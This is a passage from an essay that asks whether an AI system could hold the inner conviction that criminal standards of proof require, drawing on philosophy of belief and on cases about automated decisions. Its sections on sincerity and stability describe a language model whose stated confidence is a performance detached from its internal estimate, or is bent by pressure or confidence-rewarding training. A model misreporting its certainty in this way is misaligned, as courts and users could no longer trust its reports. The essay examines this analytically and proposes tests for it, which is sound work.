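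These cases don't quite show that a juror may convict without believing the charge. The excluded confession shows that she must sometimes acquit a man she believes guilty, and the presumption concerns property. The two sides disagree about a juror who accepts that the evidence meets the standard but still doesn't believe the charge. On Ferrer Beltrán's view she should convict, but under the German court's rule in Anastasia, which requires the judge to overcome her doubts, she should not.

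The German answer has some merit. Even if the juror can't put her doubt into words, it may come from a real weakness in the evidence that no list of criteria mentions. But in that case her doubt is valuable because it tends to arise when the evidence is weak, so its value depends on how reliably it does so. This would give a court reason to want a second check on the evidence, but it wouldn't show that the check must be a belief.

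### How much judgment remains

Several critics who share the aim of making verdicts less subjective deny that these standards achieve it. In a friendly review, *Ferrer Beltrán, Jordi. Prueba sin convicción*, Nieva-Fenoll (2021) points out that a court has to decide which rival hypotheses are "plausible" and, under another of the standards, whether the data fit together "coherently". He regards both as largely subjective, especially when the court is explaining human behaviour. The standards Laudan suggested have the same problem. Under one of them, jurors must convict if the prosecution's story is plausible and they cannot imagine a plausible story in which the accused is innocent, so an unimaginative juror would convict more often.

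Calderón Meynier (2023), in *Acerca del irreductible ámbito de subjetividad en la formulación y aplicación*, traces the difficulty to the use of concepts in general, arguing that forming and applying any concept, including that of a "standard of proof", involves some subjectivity. Dei Vecchi (2022), in *Prueba sin convicción en su justa medida*, concludes that Ferrer Beltrán has to give up the claim to objectivity, and proposes a different reading of the formulas.

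González Lagier makes the most detailed objection. He lists twelve criteria for judging how well evidence supports a hypothesis, including how many separate items support it, how reliable they are and how many rival hypotheses they eliminate. A hypothesis that meets five of these criteria strongly might be better supported than one that meets nine weakly. So no fixed selection of criteria can guarantee that a hypothesis that passes is better supported than one that fails. Refutation is also a matter of degree. To refute the burglar's story about the alley, the court must accept that the face on the recording is his, and it needs some standard for accepting that.

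This is a good argument against treating the standard as a checklist, but a weaker one for bringing conviction back. Carbonell Bellolio reports that Ferrer Beltrán concedes that vagueness can be reduced but not eliminated. Calderón Meynier notes that Ferrer Beltrán now prefers to call his standards "intersubjectively controllable", meaning that other people can check how a court applied them. For example, deciding whether the alley story is plausible takes judgment, but the judgment is about the story. An appeal court can examine the same story and disagree, though it cannot examine whether a juror felt sure.

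Coloma Correa and colleagues defend subjective standards more directly. They argue that a standard is meant to make decisions consistent, so a subjective formula is a real standard if it does that. They cite a study by the American researchers Kalven and Zeisel, in which judge and jury agreed on the verdict in about eight in ten criminal trials, although judges and jurors come from different backgrounds. They add that deliberation, and the duty to give reasons where one applies, push judges and jurors to rely on the evidence, whatever the formula's wording.

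The figure is less helpful than it looks, because the evidence in most trials may have pointed so clearly one way that judge and jury would have reached the same verdicts under almost any instruction. And if deliberation and written reasons are what tie verdicts to evidence, a court could keep both and drop the question about conviction.

### A Nicaraguan jury before the Inter-American Court

In V.R.P., V.P.C. and others v. Nicaragua, decided on 8 March 2018, the Inter-American Court of Human Rights had the chance to reject inner conviction and declined. The case began with the trial of a man accused of raping his eight-year-old daughter. At the end of the hearing, one of his lawyers handed the head of the jury a bag and two sheets of paper, which the prosecution never saw. The jury deliberated for about fifteen minutes and acquitted him. The jury's instructions, which also had to hang in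 large letters in the jury room, closely translated article 353, including the question "¿Tenéis una íntima convicción?"

The girl's representatives argued that a verdict without reasons violated due process, because nobody could tell whether it rested on the evidence, the bag or political pressure. The Court condemned Nicaragua over the way this trial was run, but it upheld the jury system. It held that inner conviction "is not an arbitrary criterion" and that every verdict has reasons, even if a jury by its nature does not express them. But someone who knows the evidence and the arguments must be able to reconstruct a rational path to the verdict. Otherwise, the jury acted arbitrarily.

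Ferrer Beltrán finds this contradictory, since the same judgment defines giving reasons as stating them outwardly. He suspects the Court had political motives, because it noted that 21 of the 35 members of the Organization of American States have jury trials. He also thinks the reconstruction is impossible. If Pedro's rule is to close the window when there is good evidence of rain, and he had a reliable forecast, anyone can work out what justified closing it, but nobody else can work that out if his rule is to close it when he feels convinced.

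That seems too strong. A reviewer can still ask whether the evidence would allow a rational person to convict, as American courts have done since Jackson v. Virginia. But she can't tell whether the jury required enough evidence, which was Ferrer Beltrán's original point. So the ruling doesn't refute his criticism as philosophy, but it does show that it is not the law, at least for juries in the Americas.

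Part of the Court's reasoning would not carry over to machines. One purpose of written reasons is to let the public scrutinise its courts, and the Court thought juries served that purpose in another way, because ordinary citizens take part in the decision. An AI system is not a citizen, so even a court that excuses jurors from giving reasons would have no similar ground for excusing a machine.

### How fair people find AI judges

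Clermont suggests that the demand for conviction helps courts keep the public's trust. People might find a verdict unfair if nobody was convinced of it, however good the reasons for it. Theory can't settle whether they would, and researchers have tested similar questions but not exactly this one.

*Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), by Benjamin Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia, reports two experiments in which participants rated the fairness of legal proceedings before a human or an AI judge. Participants rated the human judge as fairer, a difference the researchers call the "human-AI fairness gap". The gap narrowed when the AI judge gave the parties a hearing and when its decisions were easier to interpret, and the researchers think such measures might close it. Participants seemed to favor human judges largely because they expected them to be more accurate and to consider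 the case more thoroughly.

Gizem Yalcin and colleagues found a similar preference in *Perceptions of Justice by Algorithms* (2023), which reports two experiments with 1,822 participants. People recognised that an algorithmic judge would be cheaper and faster, but they trusted a human judge more and were more willing to take a case to one. Their trust in the algorithm was especially low when the case was emotionally complex.

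Neither project isolates belief. *Having Your Day in Robot Court* separates the effects of a hearing and of interpretability from the effect of having a human judge. But replacing a human with a machine changes many things, including empathy, accountability, familiarity and any capacity for conviction. To isolate belief, researchers would have to hold the judge, the hearing, the reasons and the accuracy constant. They could then tell some participants that the judge was personally convinced, and others that she found the legal standard met without being sure herself. If both groups gave the same ratings, the public would seem to care less about conviction than the solemn wording of article 353 suggests.

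### What a machine would have to do

If conviction doesn't matter, a court could assess an AI system by its work. The American law professor Eugene Volokh proposed doing so in *Chief Justice Robots* (2019). The program and several human judges would write opinions in the same cases, and a panel of experts would grade them without knowing which were the program's. If the program's opinions were at least as persuasive as the average judge's, Volokh would consider it good enough for the job, whether or not it understood or believed anything.

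This test is too easy to pass for findings of fact. An opinion can be persuasive and still describe the evidence wrongly, and a panel that reads only the opinion won't notice. On Ferrer Beltrán's view, the graders would need the whole case file. They could also use his criteria for a properly reasoned finding. The decider must assess how reliable each piece of evidence is and then how far all of it together supports each side's account. She must also identify the standard that applies and say whether either account meets it. He doubts that lay jurors can learn to do this for a single trial, so his argument counts against juries at least as much as against machines.

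This view also changes what a machine's explanation is for. Gless wanted explanations that report what really led to the decision. People who see reasons as justification care much less whether the stated reasons were the decider's real ones, provided they are sound. On their view, a language model could write an acceptable judgment even if its explanation did not describe the computation behind the verdict.

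Judging a verdict by its written reasons is hard to fault in a clear case. In a close case, where the standard leaves room for judgment, a skilled writer can often produce respectable reasons for either result, and a reader can't tell from them whether the accused's ethnicity, for example, tipped the balance. A court can't have a human judge decide the case afresh to find out, but it can give a model the same file with only the ethnicity changed and see whether the verdict changes.

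Reliability is harder to establish. Courts almost never learn afterwards who was guilty, so, as González Lagier points out, nobody can check whether a standard of proof produces the intended balance of errors. Laudan held that the reasonable-doubt standard lets a great many guilty people go free, but Dei Vecchi argues in *Laudan's Error* that Laudan adequately supported neither the number nor the claim that the standard is to blame. Researchers can test a model on staged cases or on questions with known answers, and measure whether it is right as often as its stated confidence implies. Those results carry over to a criminal trial only if the model handles lying witnesses and missing evidence about as well as it handles the test.

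## The view that a working belief inside the machine would be enough

Ferrer Beltrán would drop the demand for belief, but one could instead keep it and deny that only a person can meet it. Many philosophers define a belief by what it does, as a state that responds to evidence, combines with other states and guides action. On this functional account, anything with such a state has a belief, whether it runs on neurons or on computer chips.

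Suppose a language model is given the file on a pharmacy robbery. A shop assistant recognised the defendant, and the defendant's phone connected to a nearby mast at the time of the robbery, but his sister says he was at home with her. When the court asks whether he was at the scene, the model outputs "I am 95 percent sure he was." On the functional account, whether the model believes this depends on whether something inside it plays the part that a juror's belief would play.

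### The job a belief does

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief* (2006) compares mental states to hard drives, which can be made of plastic or steel and use magnetic tape or lasers. A device counts as a hard drive because of what it does when connected to a computer. Similarly, a mental state counts as a belief because of its typical causes and effects. Looking at a red shirt in good light normally causes the belief that it is red, and believing that one thing implies another leads people to infer the second from the first. A belief also combines with a desire to produce an intention, and leads the person to say what she believes when conditions favour candour.

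*AI Wellbeing* (2025) points out that functionalism can't settle whether machines have beliefs until someone specifies the job a state must do to count as a belief. If the job is to dispose a system to behave and reason in certain ways, then language agents, which are programs that use a language model to plan and act, can have beliefs. Philosophers who tie the job closely to the workings of human psychology may deny this, because these systems work so differently inside.

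In *True Believers*, the philosopher Daniel Dennett (1981) argues that a system has beliefs if an observer can reliably predict a wide range of its behaviour by treating it as a rational agent. The observer works out what the system ought to believe and want, then predicts that it will act accordingly. The system's beliefs are those included in the interpretation that best predicts its behaviour.

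A lectern seems to pass a behavioural test for belief, since one can "predict" that it will stay put by supposing that it believes it is at the centre of the civilised world and wants to remain there. Dennett answers that everyone already knew the lectern would stay put, so attributing beliefs to it adds no predictive power. A thermostat does slightly better, but its state concerns the room's heat only because someone connected it to a boiler. Connected to a water tank, the same mechanism would regulate the water level. As an engineer adds eyes, some knowledge of geography and the task of buying fuel, the mechanism can do fewer other jobs, and it becomes harder to deny that its states are about heat. The behavioural test therefore requires a good deal of internal structure.

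*Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) finds no strong evidence that language models have the intentionality (states that are about something) that people attribute to them. According to the paper, even if a model's words refer to things in the world, that wouldn't show that there is a mind behind them. But Dennett's thermostat example suggests that aboutness comes in degrees. The model in the pharmacy case has only text to go on, as does a judge who decides an appeal on the papers without having met the defendant. Still, the model must relate the phone mast to the shop's location and consider why a sister might lie, and few subjects other than the case itself would fit all of these details.

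Dennett also warns that language makes people's attitudes look more exact than they are. He imagines a waiter who responds to an order of baked beans by asking, "How many?" A juror asked for a percentage would be in a similar position to the customer. It would be unfair to require a model to contain a state with a value of exactly 0.95 when no human belief is likely to be that precise.

In *A Phenomenal, Dispositional Account of Belief*, Schwitzgebel (2002) describes belief as a cluster of dispositions. A juror who believes that the defendant was at the pharmacy will tend to say so in the jury room, to conclude that the sister is lying or mistaken, and to feel surprised if a camera shows the defendant in another town. No single disposition is necessary or sufficient, and someone with only some of them may be in between believing and not believing. Circumstances can also excuse a juror who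 doesn't act as a believer would. If a gunman is threatening her, her silence doesn't count against her belief, provided that she would behave as usual once he left.

### Standards for belief in a language model

Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, ask what a state inside a model would have to be like to count as a belief. They look inside because the usual ways of finding out what a person believes fail for models. For example, an experimenter can pay people for honest probabilities with the Brier score, which pays 1 − (1 − x)² dollars if the claim is true and 1 − x² if it is false, where x is the stated probability. If the person's real credence is p, the expected payment is 1 − p(1 − p) − (x − p)², which is highest when x equals p, so exaggerating lowers the expected payment. The experimenter can't rely on this incentive with a model, because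 the model can't receive the money and nobody knows whether it would want it.

Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that language models' behaviour was too limited to reveal stable beliefs. This now looks too pessimistic. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) found that a single inferred degree of belief predicts highly capable models' answers to 16 kinds of question. Looking inside a model is still useful, because behaviour alone may not reveal what produced a particular statement.

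Researchers record a model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and train a probe, a simple classifier or regression, to read some quantity from them. If the activations for true sentences lie in one direction and those for false sentences in the opposite one, the probe may have found how the model represents truth. But it may have found something else, so Herrmann and Levinstein set four standards for belief, each of which an internal state can meet to a greater or lesser degree.

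**Accuracy.** The readings should be right about settled facts that the model ought to know, because true beliefs are supposed to help explain why it performs well. Accuracy alone is not enough, because on most lists of settled facts the true statements are also the ones widely accepted in the West, so accurate readings could be tracking acceptance instead of truth. In earlier work, Herrmann and Levinstein found that probes that did well on plain sentences failed when the sentences contained "not".

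The state should be coherent. If it assigns a probability of 0.95 to the claim that the defendant was at the pharmacy, it should assign about 0.05 to the claim that he was elsewhere, and no more than 0.95 to the claim that he was there with a knife. Rewording a claim shouldn't change its probability. Researchers can check all this without knowing where he was.

**Uniformity** means that the same method of reading a model's beliefs should work across subjects. A court would depend heavily on this, because researchers can train a probe on the locations of cities but not on the whereabouts of this defendant. Herrmann and Levinstein admit that there is some weak evidence against uniformity and that they require it partly because it makes measurement easier. Schwitzgebel, in *Dispositionalism, Yay! Representationalism, Boo!*, rejects the idea that believing something requires a matching stored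 representation. If he is right, a model could believe that the defendant was at the scene without having a single pattern that a probe could find, so a failed search wouldn't prove that it had no belief.

The **use** requirement is that the model must rely on the state when it works out what to write. Herrmann and Levinstein imagine asking a model what to take out in the rain, and it recommends an umbrella. Researchers then steer the model by adding a direction to its activations that pushes those for "umbrellas help keep people dry" towards falsity, and it recommends a newspaper instead. This change would show that the state had influenced its recommendation. However, conduct also depends on what a system is trying to do. For example, an honest witness and a liar both do better with true beliefs, but they say different things.

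### What sincerity adds

A model could meet all four standards and still misreport its belief. The legal rules also demand a sincere declaration. In *A Taxonomy of Illocutionary Acts*, John Searle argues that anyone who asserts something expresses a belief in it, even when lying. This is why it sounds wrong to say "I state that he was there but I do not believe it". The assertion is sincere only if the speaker holds that belief, which Searle calls its sincerity condition.

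Most official declarations don't express a belief, so a head of state can't lie by declaring war, even if the decision is foolish. A guilty verdict settles the defendant's legal position but also makes a factual claim, so Searle concludes that a judge or jury can lie in giving one, though the verdict still takes effect. Cohen, who wanted juries to say what they accept, would dispute that a verdict expresses belief, but Searle's account fits the French ballot slip, which appeals to honour and conscience.

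In *Truth and Truthfulness*, Williams (2002) describes sincerity as a disposition to make sure that one's assertions express what one believes. In the simplest cases this takes no effort, because people spontaneously say what they believe, and pretending is a departure from that. We cannot assume the same of a language model, because the words it produces most readily may be the ones somebody else would have used.

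Williams thinks trustworthy speech takes more than avoiding lies. In his example, a woman says "Someone has been opening your mail" when she opened it herself. A model could likewise report its confidence honestly and mention that the shop assistant recognised the defendant, but leave out that she had first picked another man.

For a model's stated certainty to express its internal estimate, the estimate must also help produce the statement. Otherwise the stated certainty is a performance, even if it matches the estimate. A model that answered "95 percent" to every question, for example, would sometimes match its internal estimate by luck.

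### Four tests

The functional account requires a state that responds to evidence and guides action, and sincerity requires the report to come from that state. A court would also need all this to hold outside the laboratory. That gives four tests:

1. Tracking: does the model's confidence follow the truth?
2. Source: does its report come from the internal state?
3. Conduct: does that state guide what it does?
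4. Stability: do these links hold under training, instruction and pressure?

If the model's confidence tracks the truth, about 95 in every 100 claims that it rates at 95 percent should be true. This has to be tested over many claims with known answers, because a 95 percent rating in one case is compatible with the defendant's having been at home. The model's confidence should also respond to the file, and fall if it emerges that the defendant's brother had the phone that day. If researchers delete the phone record and the identification and the rating stays at 95 percent, the evidence isn't producing it, and the answer is only a show of confidence. Overconfidence is a different fault from pretense. If only 80 in 100 of the claims rated at 95 percent are true, but the ratings rise and fall with the evidence, the model resembles a juror who is too sure of herself, and a court may have to reject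 both of them.

To test whether the model's stated certainty comes from its internal estimate, researchers would find the state that carries the estimate and steer it downwards. The stated number should then drop. If it stays at 95 percent, or if it rises when the estimate hasn't changed, the stated certainty doesn't reflect the estimate. A correlation between the two wouldn't be enough, since the case file could affect them separately. For example, the evidence in a police report might determine the estimate while the report's confident wording raised the stated number. Researchers would also have to check that steering hadn't made the model write lower numbers about everything.

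Smolin and Wilder test a model's conduct by asking it for decisions and varying how bad each error is. Suppose the court tells the model that wrongly placing the defendant at the scene is 10 times as bad as wrongly clearing him. That is Blackstone's ratio, which sets a threshold of about 91 percent, so a model that is 95 percent sure should place him there. If the court makes the error 30 times as bad, the threshold rises to 30/31, or about 97 percent, and the model should decline. If the model reports 95 percent confidence but decides as if the probability were 50 percent, its reported confidence isn't guiding its decisions.

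A model that passed in this way would show that it has a working credence, which is less than the German court asked for in Anastasia. A judge who believes that the defendant was there treats his presence as a fact in her later reasoning and stops factoring in the remaining 5 percent of doubt, though new evidence could make her reopen the question. If a model says "I am convinced" but still factors that doubt into every decision, it is only performing conviction, even if it reports its probability honestly.

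The defence lawyer could test the belief's stability by replying, "You can't be serious", without offering new evidence. If the model's answer falls to 60 percent while its internal estimate stays at 0.95, the new answer is a performance prompted by the lawyer's annoyance. If the estimate falls too, the answer is still sincere, but the belief is too easily swayed. An instruction to sound certain is more like Schwitzgebel's gunman. A model that obeys and says 99 percent is performing on that occasion, but it may still have the belief if its answers return to normal without the instruction.

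Training can do more lasting damage, for example if developers reward confident-sounding answers until the system's report no longer depends on its estimate. Herrmann and Levinstein leave open how stable a model's beliefs must be over time, and they hesitate to say that a model has no beliefs just because those beliefs shift during training. A court would need to be stricter and repeat the tests for each new version. *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests requiring that an account of a system's beliefs also predict its behaviour in unfamiliar situations. That is a sensible condition for a court, since the case it has to decide will not be among the test cases.

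### Whose belief it is

A model might say 95 percent when told to write as the prosecutor and 40 percent when told to write as the defence. It is unclear which, if either, is the model's own view. Smolin and Wilder distinguish three possible owners of a belief: the underlying trained model, one run of it on a particular text, and the character it is playing. To compare these, they let a model reason for a while, then branch it into separate continuations and question each one. They find that beliefs change meaningfully during the reasoning, so it sometimes makes sense to assign a belief to the run, but they don't claim to have settled the matter.

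Playing a part doesn't rule out having a view, since a barrister can argue for an acquittal while privately thinking that her client did it. If the model's internal estimate of guilt stays near 95 percent while it gives a figure of 40 percent for the defence, the 40 percent belongs to the role and the internal estimate is the model's opinion. If the internal estimate changes with the role, the court has found only the opinions of the characters the model plays. The court could tell the model to play an impartial judge and use that character's opinion, but the verdict might then depend on how the instruction is worded.

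Even with a fixed instruction, an AI might reach conviction in 70 runs out of 100 and end in doubt in the other 30. Courts have never had to deal with this, because a human judge decides a case only once. They would need a rule about which run counts or how many must agree, and the functional account doesn't supply one.

### Whether conviction must be felt

A different objection is that a state could do everything a belief does without feeling like anything. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the philosopher Declan Smithies holds that to believe something is to be disposed to feel conviction about it. If he is right, the four tests leave out the conviction that article 353 requires.

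Schwitzgebel's account offers a partial reply. He includes feelings in the cluster of dispositions that make up a belief, but no single disposition is essential, so a missing feeling of surprise needn't rule out belief. A model with no experience at all, though, would lack every disposition to feel, and he leaves it to context how closely a believer must match the cluster. On his view, such a model might well be an in-between case.

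The legal texts don't settle whether conviction must be felt. Webster refers to jurors who "feel an abiding conviction", which favours Smithies, whereas article 353 refers to an impression on the reason. A juror asleep between two days of the trial feels nothing about the defendant, yet she still believes what she believed that afternoon. Smithies can reply that she would feel convinced if she woke and thought about it. Nobody knows whether anything comparable is true of a language model, and none of the four tests would reveal it. A court that requires felt conviction therefore can't establish that a machine has it, and has much weaker grounds for assuming that a machine can feel convinced than for assuming that a juror can.

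### Whether the machine could answer for its verdict

Passing the tests also wouldn't give the model any authority. Searle notes that pronouncing someone guilty requires a position in an institution. A spectator in the gallery may sincerely believe that the defendant was at the pharmacy, and say so, without convicting anyone. Legislators could in principle give a machine such a position, so its lack of authority is no reason to think that it lacks inner conviction.

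Williams raises a harder problem by insisting that trust between people requires more than predictable behaviour. People who trust one another know that the other person has desires and temptations, and they value being trustworthy for its own sake. The four tests measure predictable behaviour and what produces it, so a model could pass all of them without caring whether it deserved the court's trust.

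Someone who defends the functional account should concede that having a belief and reporting it truthfully are different from being answerable for what follows. A young child can do the first two without being fit to sit on a jury. If the defendant goes to prison and it turns out that he was at home with his sister, he can demand an explanation from whoever put the model in the courtroom. The model's report that it was 95 percent sure may have been sincere, but that wouldn't make the model answerable to him.

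## The view that the belief must belong to the people behind the machine

If a person has to answer for an automated decision, it seems natural to look for the required belief in that person too. On this view, an AI system is a tool like a breathalyser, and courts should ask what the people who built it, ran it or signed its output had in mind. Courts have had to do this in disputes over a tax letter, a home video and some cryptocurrency. None of these was a criminal trial, but each depended on a state of mind that was hard to find in anyone.

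### A letter nobody read

In late 2014 Joseph Pintarich owed the Australian Taxation Office about A$1.16 million, including about A$335,000 in interest, which his accountant asked the office to waive. The officer handling the request, Mr Celantano, discussed payment with Pintarich by phone, entered data into a computer template and had the resulting letter sent without reading it. According to the letter, the office would accept a "payout figure" of A$839,115.43, including interest, if Pintarich paid by 30 January 2015. He used the letter to get a bank loan and paid on time. The tax office later told him that the letter was a mistake and that he still owed most of the interest.

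Pintarich lost his appeal to the Federal Court of Australia by two votes to one (*Pintarich v Deputy Commissioner of Taxation*, 2018). The majority accepted that the letter would naturally be read as settling the whole debt. But they held that a decision to waive interest requires "a mental process of reaching a conclusion" as well as an outward act that expresses it. Celantano had reached no conclusion about the interest, partly because he wrongly thought he had no authority to waive so much. The High Court refused to hear a further appeal, as Huggins (2018) reports in *Automated Processes and Administrative Law*.

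Justice Kerr, dissenting, thought that the majority's picture of decision-making "may be rapidly becoming an artefact of the past", because automated systems now make complex decisions without human thought. He would have asked whether the officer was acting within the agency's normal practices and whether the world at large would see the result as a decision. In his view, an official who dictates a letter and signs a garbled version without checking it has still made a decision, and so has a court whose order fails to express what the judges intended. If agencies could disown their letters by pointing to what an officer was privately thinking, nobody could rely on those letters.

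Kerr has the stronger argument about fairness to taxpayers, but his test doesn't apply to inner conviction, because article 353 requires more than an outward act. A juror who writes "yes" on the wrong slip hasn't expressed a conviction, even if her vote is valid.

The majority's reasoning also doesn't show that a machine can't have the required mental process. Nobody argued that the template had one, and a program that pastes figures into a form letter would fail any functionalist test for one. The majority accepted, too, that its account of a decision might not fit every legal question.

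### Statutes that treat a computer's output as a decision

Parliaments can avoid the problem by legislating. Kerr cited section 66 of Australia's Business Names Registration Act, under which a computer program's decisions count as those of a government agency. Huggins cites a 2017 count of 29 provisions that let computers make decisions for officials. Brennan, Sacher and Santow (2026) put the number at 46 by 2024 in *Inquiry into the National Disability Insurance Scheme Amendment*, a submission to a Senate committee.

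The Office of Parliamentary Counsel's *Instructor Guidance Note—Automated decision making* (2026) describes Australia's standard method for drafting these provisions. An automated system needs express authority from Parliament to make an administrative decision. The law must also nominate a natural person, by position or title, as ultimately responsible, typically by treating the system's decision as that person's own. The nominee is usually a minister or the head of an agency. Although the rule calls for a natural person, the nominee can also be the agency itself if it has its own legal personality.

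This settles who has to defend the decision, but it doesn't give anyone a belief, since the minister may never have heard of the case. A legislature could likewise declare that a program's verdict counts as the verdict of the court's president. The president would be answerable for it, but she couldn't honestly say she was convinced.

As introduced in May 2026, the government's bill on the National Disability Insurance Scheme, which funds support for disabled Australians, went further. Its proposed section 59B(4) allowed the head of the scheme's agency to arrange for computer programs to act even where the task involved exercising a discretion, making an evaluative judgment or forming a state of mind. Brennan and colleagues knew of no precedent in Australian law for automating discretionary decisions so explicitly, and recommended that agencies generally not automate the forming of a state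 of mind. A July amendment, explained in the Department of Health, Disability and Ageing's *Changes to the NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Bill* (2026), requires the agency to publish details of certain automated arrangements at least seven days before they start. Parliament passed the bill on 19 August, according to the NDIS Commission's *Parliament passed NDIS Amendment (Securing the NDIS for Future Generations) Act 2026* (2026).

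The phrase about forming a state of mind could mean that the program itself forms one. More plausibly, the drafters meant that the legal requirement would count as met once the program had run. On that reading, the clause would waive the mental requirement rather than help a machine satisfy it.

Australia still has no general law on automated government decisions. On 7 September, the member of parliament Kate Chaney introduced a bill for one, the *Automated Decision-Making (ADM) Bill 2026*. The government is unlikely to support the bill because it is developing its own safeguards, according to *Push for path to appeal computer determined health care* (2026), on Chaney's website. A narrower change, described in Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Automated Decision Making* (2025), requires privacy policies to include key details of automated decision-making from 10 December 2026.

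### Good-faith belief about 200 videos

In February 2007 Stephanie Lenz uploaded to YouTube a 29-second video of her toddler bobbing up and down in the kitchen to Prince's "Let's Go Crazy". An assistant at Universal, which enforced Prince's copyrights, found it on one of his daily searches. Universal then listed it among more than 200 videos in a notice to YouTube, which took it down. Under American law such a notice must state a good-faith belief that the law does not authorise the use. Lenz sued, arguing that Universal had formed no such belief because it had never considered fair use, the doctrine that permits some unlicensed copying.

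The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held in *Lenz v. Universal Music* (2015, amended 2016) that a copyright holder must consider fair use before sending a takedown notice. The holder's belief that a use isn't fair is subjective, so a court can't dispute it merely because the judges would have reached the opposite conclusion. But a company that only pretends to consider fair use is liable. The court left it to a jury to decide whether the review by Universal's assistant was enough to form a belief.

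In its original 2015 opinion, the Ninth Circuit also noted, "without passing judgment", that algorithms appeared to be a "valid and good faith middle ground" for companies with a lot of material to check. For example, a program might flag a video if its pictures and sound both matched the same copyrighted work and nearly all of the video came from that work. Employees could then review whatever the program had not caught. The court removed this passage in 2016. JD Supra's *The Dancing Baby Returns* lists two other deletions, including a statement that considering fair use "need not be searching or intensive".

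The court had never ruled on algorithms, so removing the passage didn't make them unlawful. That left open whether a company can believe in good faith that a video infringes copyright when none of its employees has watched it. The company's staff might know the filter well, have measured how often it errs, and sincerely expect any video it flags to be infringing. Their belief is real, but it is about flagged videos in general, much as the prosecutor's 99 percent was about the concert crowd. It may be good enough for a takedown, which the user can contest with a counter-notice, but a criminal court needs a belief about one defendant.

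Judge Milan Smith, who dissented in part, would have ruled for Lenz without a trial. He reasoned that people who know they haven't considered fair use also know they have no basis for claiming a belief about it. Claiming one is therefore a knowing misrepresentation, even if the video turns out to infringe.

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a similar requirement. Article 16 calls for notices of illegal content to include a statement of the sender's "bona fide belief" that the information and allegations are accurate and complete. On paper this covers more than the American statement, which concerns only whether the use is authorised. The sender may be an "individual or entity", so under the Act an organisation can hold the belief. The Act also relies less on that belief to deter abuse. American law lets the user sue a sender who knowingly misrepresents that material is infringing,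 whereas article 23 of the Act makes platforms suspend the processing of notices from people who frequently send manifestly unfounded ones. A company with an accurate filter would be unlikely to face that sanction, whatever its staff believed.

### What the programmer knew

Judges in Singapore had to decide whose knowledge counts when two programs make a contract. On 19 April 2017, the trading firm B2C2's program sold about 309 ether for about 3,093 bitcoin on Quoine's cryptocurrency exchange, roughly 250 times the market rate. Quoine had changed some passwords and forgotten to update its own trading program, which stopped receiving outside prices, and the supply of orders on the exchange dwindled. The exchange's software then forced two customers who had borrowed ether to buy it at the best price on offer, about 10 bitcoin per ether. B2C2's director, Maxime Boonen, had programmed that price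 as a fallback so that his software would always have a number to work with.

Quoine cancelled the trades and B2C2 sued. Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a fundamental mistake and B2C2 knew it. But no human on either side had known the trades were taking place.

In *Quoine Pte Ltd v B2C2 Ltd* (2020), the majority of the Singapore Court of Appeal doubted that the mistake was of the relevant kind, but still considered what B2C2 knew. They looked at the state of mind of its programmer, Boonen, from when he wrote the program until it made the contract. It would have counted against B2C2 if Boonen had set the price knowing that only a mistaken trader would ever accept it and intending to profit, or if he had later learned of the fault and left the program running to exploit it. The trial judge had found that he chose the price mainly to protect his company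 against unexpected events, so Quoine had no right to cancel.

Jonathan Mance, dissenting, wrote that "Computers are outworkers, not overlords". He would have asked what Boonen would have believed if he had known the circumstances of the trades. The answer was fairly clear, because the next morning Boonen emailed Quoine about a "Major Quoine database breakdown".

The majority's approach depends on the program being deterministic, meaning that it always gives the same output for the same input and does only what its programmer specified. The trial judge expected the law to develop further for artificial intelligence that could be said "to have a mind of its own".

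The approach fails even sooner for inner conviction. Boonen could choose in advance what price his company would ask for ether, but the engineers who train a language model can't be convinced in advance that a particular man robbed a pharmacy, because they have never heard of him and the robbery may not have happened yet. Mance's question doesn't help either, because what an engineer would have believed if she had read the case file is not a conviction anyone actually held.

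The trial judge also mentioned a kitchen blender, where what matters is the intention of the person who put in the ingredients and switched it on. In a courtroom, the person in that position is the judge or juror who uses the machine. If the conviction must belong to someone behind the machine, that user is the only plausible candidate.

### Laws that reserve judgment to people

European lawmakers have mostly taken this position. Recital 61 of the EU's AI Act states that AI tools can support judges' decision-making but should not replace it, and that the final decision must remain "a human-driven activity". A recital explains a law but is not binding by itself. The binding part of the act allows systems that help courts interpret facts and apply the law, but regulates them as high-risk. Under article 14, the people who oversee such systems will have to be able to notice their own tendency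 to rely on the output automatically.

Since 1978, France has prohibited courts from basing a decision that involves assessing a person's behaviour on automated processing of personal data intended to evaluate aspects of his personality. The prohibition is now in article 47 of its data protection law. It would stop a court from relying on a program that rated the pharmacy defendant as aggressive, but not obviously on one that worked out from phone records where he was. The law on who sits in an assize court, together with the question those people must answer under article 353, is what prevents a program from giving the verdict.

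The October 2025 version of the judiciary's AI guidance for England and Wales makes judges personally responsible for material produced in their name and advises them against using AI tools for legal analysis. Rules like these ensure that a person makes the decision and answers for it, but they don't specify how much of the thinking that person must do.

### A judge who adopts an AI's finding

Suppose a judge is trying the pharmacy case without a jury. An AI system gives her a draft finding that the defendant was at the scene, with four pages of reasons and a stated confidence of 95 percent. She adopts it word for word.

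Copying alone doesn't settle whether the conviction is the judge's own. In Cojocaru v. British Columbia Women's Hospital (2013), the Supreme Court of Canada considered a medical negligence judgment in which 321 of the 368 paragraphs came almost verbatim from the plaintiffs' submissions. It held that copying on this scale was bad practice but did not by itself invalidate the judgment. The losing side had to show that a reasonable person would conclude that the judge had failed to put his mind to the issues and decide them independently. An AI draft differs in that the parties may not know it exists, whereas the hospital had seen the plaintiffs' submissions and could answer them.

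If the judge signs without reading the file or the draft, she is in Celantano's position, and Judge Smith's reasoning applies to her. She knows she hasn't considered the evidence, so if she declares herself convinced, she is knowingly misrepresenting her state of mind.

It is harder to say what is wrong if she reads only the draft and believes it because the system has a good record. People often form beliefs on trust, and a judge who can't check a DNA analysis may properly believe the expert who carried it out. Her belief in the defendant's guilt would be real, but she would have reached it in the wrong way. The parties can cross-examine an expert, whose evidence is normally one item among several. Here she relies on the draft to weigh all the evidence, but under a rule like article 427 she may rely only on evidence that the parties have argued over in front of her.

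Now suppose the draft points out that the phone connected to the mast two minutes after the robbery. The judge checks the record, asks the defence to respond, finds the response weak and becomes convinced. That conviction is her own, although she might never have noticed the timing without the kind of help that barristers give judges every day.

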